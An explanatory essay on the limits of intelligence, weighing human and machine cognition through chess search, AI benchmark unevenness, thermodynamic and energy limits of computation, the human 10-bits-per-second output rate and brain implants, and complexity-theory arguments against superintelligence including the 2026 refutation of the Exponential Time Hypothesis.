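An item in working memory can be large if the person knows the material well. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood in random places, the master's advantage disappeared. Years of practice had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces as single items, which helped only with positions that could plausibly come up in a game.

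The result suggests that both sides of the dispute are partly right. People can become specialists in things evolution never prepared them for, including chess, and Hassabis pointed out that inventing the game at all was remarkable. But each speciality takes years to acquire and doesn't carry over very far, even to the same pieces on the same board.

LeCun says people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. "We just don't have enough memory capacity to do breadth-first tree exploration," he said, according to The Decoder. A breadth-first search examines all the positions at one level before going on to the next, and it has to store them all. The average position allows about 35 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means storing 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions, which nobody could do in their head.

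However, most traditional chess programs don't search like this either. They follow one line of play to its end, record how good the result is, then go back and try another. This depth-first method stores little more than the current line and the best result so far, and a strong player can keep track of a line four moves long. The bigger problem for people is speed. At one position per second, a person would need 17 days without a break to examine all 1.5 million positions, while a program that examines a million per second needs a second and a half.

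A standard technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. If it happens to examine moves in the best possible order, it cuts the 1.5 million positions to 2,449. A person would still need 41 minutes, which is too long for one move in a tournament. Human players manage by examining very few lines, which they choose using trained judgement. Under bounded optimality, this is the right strategy for a slow machine with a large store of patterns, but at chess it isn't enough to keep up with a fast machine that also has good judgement.

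### Uneven machines

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If design didn't matter, we would expect a system that can prove deep theorems to have no trouble with such questions.

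The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and four closely related versions of each question. When allowed several tries, they succeeded on every group of questions, so they evidently had the ability to do these tasks but didn't use it reliably.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. This is to be expected if the mistake often happens before the reasoning starts. Extra written steps give a model more serial depth, but they won't help much if its first impression missed the steam over a mug. A person who misreads a phone number has the same problem, but they can look again.

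Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, started from what ordinary people can reliably see and excluded questions that a model could answer from text or general knowledge. Models showed consistent weaknesses there too. The unevenness is therefore real, and it fits the pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1998. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the peaks.

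LeCun made a similar argument in November 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis the year before, said that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

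The comparison leaves out the teenager's 17 years of seeing and moving before the first lesson, as well as whatever evolution supplied. It is still a good argument against calling current systems superhuman at everything, but it doesn't show a limit on how far they can surpass people at other things. People can't find their way by echoes as bats can, yet they are better than bats at mathematics. By LeCun's own account, driving is one of the narrow range of tasks that human brains are good at, so it is an odd choice of test for intelligence in general.

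The proof is also relevant to whether machines have to specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either. Their best example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that one task. They also cite evidence that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for the same parameters.

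Claude, however, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions, and it helped settle a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 167 years. Mathematics, programming and ordinary argument seem to have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on many tasks can help when the tasks have something in common. They also accept that a general system could match specialised ones by developing specialised parts. That exception makes their prediction hard to test, because one could describe almost any successful generalist this way.

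LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. This is a more demanding standard than many definitions of AGI, and a single system that met it would be general in the ordinary sense. So although they reject the idea that human intelligence is general, they allow for intelligence further beyond the human level than Deutsch does.

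## How much thinking do energy and physics allow?

Any mind needs energy to compute, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy allows. The absolute limits are so far above brains and current computers that they rule out very little. People disagree more about how close the brain is to the best that a reliable machine could do on 20 watts, and about how much this matters if an artificial mind can use a billion watts.

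### The absolute limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, *kT* ln 2 is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a brain running on 20 watts could therefore rewrite at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or 78 billion per neuron.

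Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains where the heat comes from. The basic laws of physics never take two different starting states to the same end state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible pairs of inputs give the output 0, while a NOT gate loses none because its output reveals its input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations, which lose nothing, are enough for any computation. Landauer's minimum therefore applies only to machines that discard information, but these include brains and practically all computers in use.

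Another limit applies to speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the average energy of a physical system limits how many distinct states it can pass through per second. The maximum is

2*E* / π*ħ*

where *E* is the energy above the system's lowest possible level and *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. This is energy the machine contains, whereas Landauer's formula is about energy it gives off. A single joule allows 6 × 10³³ steps per second.

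Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*², as much as a one-gigawatt power station produces in almost three years. If the computer used all of that energy for logic, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among more gates wouldn't raise the total, because each gate would slow down in proportion.

No practical machine comes near this limit. Almost all of a real computer's energy is in the mass of its particles and unavailable for computing, and it uses huge numbers of electrons to store one bit reliably. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to convert its own matter into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees while keeping control of every bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) argues that gravity lowers the maximum a thousandfold for parallel computing and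 a billionfold for serial computing. A somewhat more realistic machine that stored its bits in atomic nuclei could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, vastly more than all the computers on Earth combined.

### Brains and data centres

Most neurons fire a few times a second on average, and few can sustain more than a few hundred firings a second, while computer chips go through a billion or more cycles per second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, a signal in a computer's wiring, travelling at half the speed of light, could cover 225 kilometres.

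The brain makes up for much of this by doing many things at once, with 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections, or synapses. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about how fast a computer would have to be to do the same tasks. Estimates based on how neurons and synapses work suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

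The estimate reflects what people knew in 2020, and its publisher now warns that some of the content may be outdated. It also covers only arithmetic. A computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, and somebody would have to create the software.

Nvidia's B200 chip, which AI companies installed in large numbers in 2025, performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second and draws about 1,000 watts. Less precise arithmetic is faster, and Nvidia rates its Rubin chip, introduced in 2026, at up to 5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second. The largest data centres now under construction have planned capacities of about a gigawatt or more, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 1.2 gigawatts.

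One gigawatt would power 50 million brains. If each B200 needs 2,000 watts, including cooling, networking and other equipment, a one-gigawatt site can run 500,000 of them, which together perform 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second. The number of brains this matches depends on Carlsmith's estimate.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Brains the site could match | Operations per joule, brain compared with site |
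|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 110 million | 0.4 times as many |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.1 million | 44 times as many |
| 10¹⁷ | 11,000 | 4,400 times as many |

These are peak speeds, and real programs often run at less than half of peak. The uncertainty about the brain is much larger. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the data centre is already more efficient than a brain, and at the high end it is thousands of times less efficient.

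In the middle case, the site uses 44 times as much energy per operation as a brain but still performs as many operations as a million brains, because it draws so much more power. A company can move thousands of chips to a hard problem, but a person can't increase their brain's power use much. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), demanding mental work uses only about 5 per cent more energy than rest, so even the hardest concentration adds about one watt. A million brains' worth of operations doesn't necessarily make a mind a million times more capable, because capability also depends on the software and on how well the work divides up.

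### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, almost seven million times Landauer's minimum. Jacob Cannell (2022) argues in *Brain Efficiency* that almost none of this gap is room for improvement, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what physics allows for a machine of its size.

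He begins with reliability. Heat jostles a computer's parts and can flip a bit. If the bit is protected by an energy barrier *E*, the chance of a flip is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, this chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. A barrier of 40*kT* cuts the chance to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ but takes 58 times as much energy.

Precision takes far more energy. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that uses a flow of charged particles to multiply an incoming signal by a stored strength. The number of particles varies randomly, so an accurate result needs many of them. For eight-bit precision, he estimates about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, the brain would need between 0.16 and 1.6 watts. He adds about one watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring. He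 puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, which is within a factor of ten of this minimum.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that artificial minds could far surpass human ones, rejected this in 2023. He pointed out that thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions have to move irreversibly to pass on a single spike. He couldn't see how such a system could be within a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit on thinking.

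Cannell's calculation explains what the ions might be for, so their number alone doesn't prove that the brain wastes energy. But it assumes that thinking requires these particular multiplications at this precision. He chose eight bits partly because artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits per parameter while they learn. The number of particles in his formula quadruples with each extra bit, so four-bit synapses would need only a few hundred particles. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that this kind of argument can show only that it takes one brain to simulate one brain. Cannell denied relying on simulation, but conceded that the answer depends a lot on what one means by cognition.

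Other commenters challenged Cannell's figure for wiring. He treats a wire as a chain of nanometre-long pieces that each use energy for every bit, which gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). But an ordinary 100-metre network cable carries ten billion bits per second in each direction with two to five watts at each end, or only 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's figure is therefore an engineering estimate for tightly packed wires and can't be a general law. A brain might still be unable to use less energy than he estimates, since nerve fibres are far thinner than the cable.

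In a separate argument about speed, Cannell says that a machine with as many connections as a brain would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster than the brain, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. He says the faster machine would be hotter than the surface of the sun if it were packed into the volume of a brain, but this assumes that it could lose heat only by radiation. A commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts. Such a cooling system would be very hard to build, but a data centre can avoid the problem by spreading its chips over a large building.

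The stronger part of Cannell's argument about speed concerns memory. A 2021 graphics chip could do about as many operations per second as he attributes to a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory. It would take about 1,000 such chips to hold a network the size of a brain. Together they could run 1,000 copies at human speed, but they couldn't simply run one copy 1,000 times faster, because moving data between the chips would slow it down. If Cannell is right, extra hardware makes it easier to run many minds at human speed than one mind 1,000 times faster.

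### How much this matters

Cannell thinks that by the time AI matches the brain, it will have used up most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency. Progress after that would be slower, because it would depend mainly on making more chips and supplying more power. He also thinks fixed hardware is unlikely to do everything the brain does with a small fraction of its energy. If Yudkowsky is right, better designs could get far more thinking from the same energy, and better software might get much more out of existing chips.

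Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that energy efficiency hardly matters. A computer that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $14 an hour, which Byrnes noted was less than his local minimum wage. Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 alone provided about five million brains' worth of computing. Byrnes thinks that amount is plenty for AI to be dangerous, even if chips never improve. In his view, AI still lacks the right algorithm, and whoever finds it could run it on chips that are already installed.

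Cannell also thinks that ignorance of the right algorithms is what holds AI back. He estimated that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, 1,000 chips could run 1,000 human-like agents at about one kilowatt each. A commenter compared the situation to birds and aeroplanes. Birds use very little energy per mile, but an aeroplane, which uses far more, can get from New York to London much sooner.

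Efficient hardware can also run poor programs. Minsky's universal machine, for example, became far faster once people found a better way to program it. Cannell explicitly leaves out the methods people use to discover theories or write algorithms, and he grants that the brain is probably inefficient at recent inventions such as multiplying large numbers. Another commenter pointed out that evolution could never have used a method that needs thousands of quick consecutive steps, because neurons are too slow. If such methods exist for planning or mathematics, a fast chip could use them even though the brain is close to the best possible design for slow parts.

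### Ten bits per second

Deutsch's argument requires people to keep up by using machines, so information has to get from the person to the machine and back. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

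Slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because people are also slow when they only have to take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One champion needed about 5.5 seconds to study the cube. Identifying one of its 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Other tasks give similar results.

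| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Top-level StarCraft play | 10 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think much of the gap arises because the senses process many things in parallel, while people think about only one thing at a time. They don't know why the brain has this restriction.

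Critics say the estimate leaves too much out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The brain-implant company Paradromics calculates that recording the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second would take about 465 bits per second. But this calculation treats every position as unpredictable. A knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the true figure must be much lower, just as a typist conveys much less information than a count of the keys would suggest.

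The result also depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech as a series of sounds, but about 13 for the same speech as a series of words. These differences are small compared with the gap between 10 bits per second and a billion.

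More importantly, the rate measures the choices people express, not the thinking behind them. Choosing one of 35 legal chess moves conveys at most about five bits, whether a beginner picks it at random or a grandmaster spends half an hour on it. A low rate therefore shows how slowly people can pass on the results of their thinking, but not how much thinking they do.

The estimate also bears on Cannell's argument about memory. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, roughly as many as the synapses can store, and thinks the match is probably not a coincidence. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes. If their figure is closer to what a mind needs to remember, an artificial mind might need far less memory than Cannell assumes and could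 run faster on the same chips. But they concede that unconscious learning might add more, and a brain may also need spare capacity to learn at all.

### Brain implants

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly because he thinks people communicate with computers too slowly. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

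In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a trial participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous record of 10.39. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that, according to Neuralink, this is better than most able-bodied people can do, but warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so such figures aren't directly comparable. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that a Neuralink speech prototype reached 75 words a minute. By the method used for the typist, this is about six bits per second.

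These devices are a remarkable achievement for people who can't move or speak, and they have improved quickly. An earlier implant decoded imagined handwriting at about 1.5 bits per second. But the devices have only brought users up to roughly the speed of a healthy person. Musk promises that within a few years their output will vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the brain's speed limit.

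Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why the benefit of a brain implant may not grow in proportion to its number of electrodes. More electrodes can read a person's intentions more accurately and save the effort of moving, but the person still has to form each intention. An implant might also pick up words the person considered and rejected, so they have to confirm what they meant to say. Jiang allows that the brain could contain a faster stream of thought that existing experiments have missed because they all measure behaviour.

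Ten bits per second is enough to give a machine instructions, since a 20-word request takes about ten seconds to type and can start hours of computation. Keeping up with the output is much harder. Hardware that generates 1,500 tokens per second produces about 1,100 words every second, and a person reading 250 words a minute needs about four and a half minutes to read them.

An implant that became part of a person's thinking might avoid this bottleneck. The two halves of the brain exchange signals along roughly 200 million nerve fibres, and people don't have to put those signals into words or consciously approve them. A device connected that closely could in principle share far more than 10 bits per second with the rest of the brain. But current implants record from at most a few thousand electrodes, and nobody has shown that a brain can learn to think with an artificial part in this way.

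## Do hard problems hold every mind to about the same level?

A data centre can do far more computing than a brain, but some critics of the idea of superintelligence argue that the extra computing would achieve little. They think most problems worth solving get so much harder as they grow that a mind with a thousand times the computing power could solve only slightly larger ones.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made this argument in an essay that Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and answers. Naam's main example is computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but chemists' calculations are still hard because even the fastest, least accurate methods need four times as much work when the problem doubles in size. Naam suspects that designing minds is similar. If the work grows with the square of the new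 mind's intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied similar reasoning to jobs. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he concluded that, at least for now, people who can push that boundary forward "need never fear for lack of work".

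### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Suppose two machines run the same method for the same amount of time, but one is a thousand times faster. The slower one completes about 1.1 trillion steps, which takes 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. The table shows the largest problem each can solve, depending on how the number of steps grows with problem size, *n*.

| Steps needed | Slower machine | Faster machine | Gain |
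|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 trillion | 1,000 times |
| *n*² | 1.05 million | 33 million | about 32 times |
| *n*³ | 10,300 | 103,000 | 10 times |
| 2^√*n* | 1,600 | about 2,500 | about 1.6 times |
| 2ⁿ | 40 | about 50 | about 10 units |

The critics are right about the last row, where each further thousandfold speed-up would add only another 10 units. Growth rates like the one in the second-to-last row also occur in real problems, such as finding a round trip that visits every junction once in a road network with no bridges or tunnels.

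The table assumes that both machines use the same method, but a better method can help more than a faster machine. One example is 3-SAT, a central problem in logic. The input is a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", each with at most three parts, and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables, so the slower machine could handle 40 variables and the faster one 50. In 2011, Timon Hertli proved that a randomised method from 1998 needs only about 1.308ⁿ steps. Ignoring smaller factors, the slower machine could handle 103 variables with that method.

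### Naam's 70 per cent

Naam's figure seems to come from assuming that the team could design a mind only as intelligent as itself. If the difficulty of design grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI with twice the team's ability could then design a successor √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level. But in the example the team has already built an AI twice as intelligent as itself, so the successor would be 2.83 times as intelligent as the team and 41 per cent more intelligent than the AI that designed it.

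A follow-up essay by Naam starts from a mind that can build one twice as intelligent. In the quadratic case, the next three generations reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67 times the original level, and later ones approach 4. Naam correctly concludes that this model produces no runaway growth. However, a mind four times as intelligent as a whole team of experts would still be extraordinary, and Branwen points out that an intelligence explosion doesn't require unlimited growth, only growth to well above the human level.

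Branwen also objects that an AI would never have to accept a worse successor, because it could make an exact copy of itself with almost no effort. The model also gives every generation the same amount of computing power. If each generation had twice as much as the last, the same quadratic rule would give 2, 4, 8 and 16.

### Typical cases and good-enough answers

Branwen breaks the complexity argument into steps, and he considers every one questionable or false. The first two are that the tasks that matter belong to difficult classes of problem, and that nobody can solve such problems except at small sizes. The remaining steps are that the best mind therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gets only slightly greater rewards, and has only a slightly greater effect on the world.

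People who talk about difficult problems usually have the class NP in mind. It contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies a solution. A 3-SAT solution, for example, can be checked one clause at a time. P contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different. If so, no polynomial-time method solves every case of 3-SAT or of the travelling salesman problem.

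The words "every case" matter because a few very hard cases are enough to make a problem hard in this sense. One planning program showed that an airport-scheduling problem had no solution within 65 steps by translating it into a logical formula with 1.12 million variables and 108 million clauses. For a 3-SAT formula with that many variables, the 1.308ⁿ bound has about 130,000 digits. The program succeeded because real scheduling problems have a lot of structure, which it could use to rule out huge numbers of possibilities at once. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that people used to give up once they learned that a problem was this hard in theory, but now treat it as a reason to try other approaches.

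Naam's example, protein folding, has also become more tractable in practice. He noted that some forms of the problem are exponentially hard, but AlphaFold didn't need to solve those. It predicts the shapes of proteins that evolution has produced, using patterns it learned from known structures.

A slightly imperfect answer can also take far less computation than a perfect one. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. The number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits. By June, researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so at worst his route was less than a hundredth of one per cent too long. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* A delivery company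 would have had no reason to wait for that proof before using the route. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest.

Approximation doesn't always help. If each clause in a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, setting every variable by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight possible settings of a clause's variables makes it false. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better fraction for every formula, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. So on the worst formulas, every mind with limited time would do about as well as coin tossing. But people seldom need to solve those formulas, and a good program does much better than chance on the ones they do need to solve.

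### Going round the problem

Codebreaking is one of the few activities where people face worst cases that others have deliberately created. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every key of a cipher with 128-bit keys. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about 11 billion years. If the cipher has no weakness that allows a shortcut, the complexity argument is right and the extra speed does not help.

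In practice, spies rarely try all the keys. Branwen lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks showed the US National Security Agency using, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs, tapping the cables between data centres, and getting keys through subpoenas, hacking or break-ins. None of these requires solving a hard mathematical problem. Similarly, a warehouse robot that can't find its way around as well as a person doesn't need to if its owner puts barcodes on the floor.

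It takes some ingenuity to see that a different, easier problem would do just as well. Complexity theory can't measure that ingenuity, because it measures the number of steps needed to solve a problem that is already fixed. A mind better at choosing which problem to solve could have a large advantage without solving a larger case of the same problem.

### Better guesses

If P and NP are different, the difference limits people as much as machines. Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, says we therefore can't learn anything from it about how people and machines compare. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work but aren't guaranteed to) than people have, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

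This also answers Myhrvold. A problem that is intractable for every computer is intractable for a mathematician too, so its difficulty can't protect the mathematician's job. He named chess and Go among AI's impressive achievements, but as Branwen points out, these games are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to keep mathematics out of AI's reach.

Speed can also matter more than the class of a problem suggests, because the class ignores constant factors. Careful programming and specialised chips can make the same method run hundreds or thousands of times faster. When the work grows with a low power of the problem's size, as in the first three rows of the table, a thousandfold speed-up allows problems at least ten times larger. When the work grows exponentially, the same speed-up allows only slightly larger problems, so its value depends on how useful it is to solve those.

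### What chess shows about doubling

Chess is a good test because each extra half-move (one move by one player) that a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to examine. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson played different versions of his chess computer Belle against one another, each looking a fixed number of half-moves ahead. He rated them on the Elo scale, where a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent.

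| Half-moves ahead | Rating | Gain | Approximate gain per doubling of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | – | – |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 | 130 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 | 99 |
| 7 | 2031 | 205 | 79 |
| 8 | 2208 | 177 | 68 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 | 46 |

The last column assumes that each extra half-move takes six times as much computation, or about 2.6 doublings. When alpha-beta pruning works well, it reduces this factor from about 35, the typical number of legal moves, to roughly its square root, six.

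Each doubling helped Belle less as it searched deeper. Thompson's matches were short, so the individual figures are rough, but Ernst Heinz confirmed the decline in a much larger experiment presented in 2000. He had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 17,150 games against itself at search depths from 5 to 12 half-moves. In most games, one side searched a half-move deeper than the other. As both sides searched deeper, the side with the extra half-move won a smaller share of games and drew a larger share, while its share of losses hardly changed.

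These diminishing returns support Naam, but a large advantage in computing can still be worth a lot. A thousandfold speed-up is ten doublings, which lets a program look about four half-moves further ahead. If each doubling is worth 50 points, the faster program gains 500 points and can expect to score 95 per cent against the slower one. Even at 20 points per doubling, it can expect 76 per cent. For comparison, Branwen gives Komodo, probably the best program in 2016, a rating of 3358, which is 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882.

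The faster program's problem is only slightly larger, since four half-moves are just two moves by each player, but it wins nearly every point. This contradicts the argument's assumption that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, at least in contests, where being better than the opponent is enough. The assumption is more plausible in work without an opponent. If one company's delivery routes are 0.05 per cent too long and another's are perfect, the second saves a little fuel.

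Branwen makes a similar point about brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons, nearly eleven times as many as a mouse, but it isn't eleven times as good at catching mice. People have 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, people have been to the moon. He also imagines a roundworm with 302 neurons arguing that a bigger brain would be pointless because finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult. If the complexity argument were sound, it would also show that there was no point in having a bigger brain than the worm's.

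The worm is a good counterexample to any claim that hard problems keep all minds at about the same level. The comparison with cats is weaker evidence about what more computing would do for an AI, because Deutsch describes long ages without inventions, which suggest that neurons don't fully explain the moon landings.

### The barrier that wasn't there

The complexity argument also depends on knowing which problems are hard. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a fixed number greater than zero. A better method might lower the exponent, as the one from 1998 did, but never below *cn*. If the hypothesis were true, a thousandfold speed-up could never add more than a fixed number of variables to the problems that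 could be solved in a given time. Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard.

AI systems refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate algorithms on the same day, and both take at most

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, which is exactly what the hypothesis ruled out. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, Anthropic says that one of its Claude models found the core of its algorithm without human input.

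*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's method works. The method turns the formula into a network of tables, with every pair connected, so that a certain sum over the whole network equals the number of solutions. It rewrites the requirement that connected tables agree with each other as a combination of added and subtracted terms, each of which takes less computation. It then merges groups of tables and repeats. Each round squares the number of tables and divides the exponent by about √2, so halving the exponent takes two rounds and raises the number of tables to the fourth power.

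The savings grow so slowly with the size of the problem that no one will ever benefit from them, and neither company meant its algorithm to be run. Even without the constant factor, log log *n* / √(log *n*) is about 0.97 for a million variables, and it doesn't fall to a half until there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. With the constants included, Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's algorithm as published first beats the best older methods at about 2^33,858 clauses, even when counting the solutions of an especially easy type of formula. His own improvements to the algorithm lower this to about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables even with the improvements. He also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions of this type could beat the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

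In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. That problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation needs so many extra variables that the saving disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same difficulty with many problems whose solution has to be a connected network, since the natural way to express "connected" takes about *n* log *n* variables. Some other problems do benefit in theory, such as choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end.

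Most of the hardness results that relied on the old hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, rebuilt many of them on a more cautious conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, even 0.99. If that is right, 3-SAT will never move into the 2^√*n* row of the table, and a thousandfold speed-up will still let a solver handle only a few more variables at any practical size.

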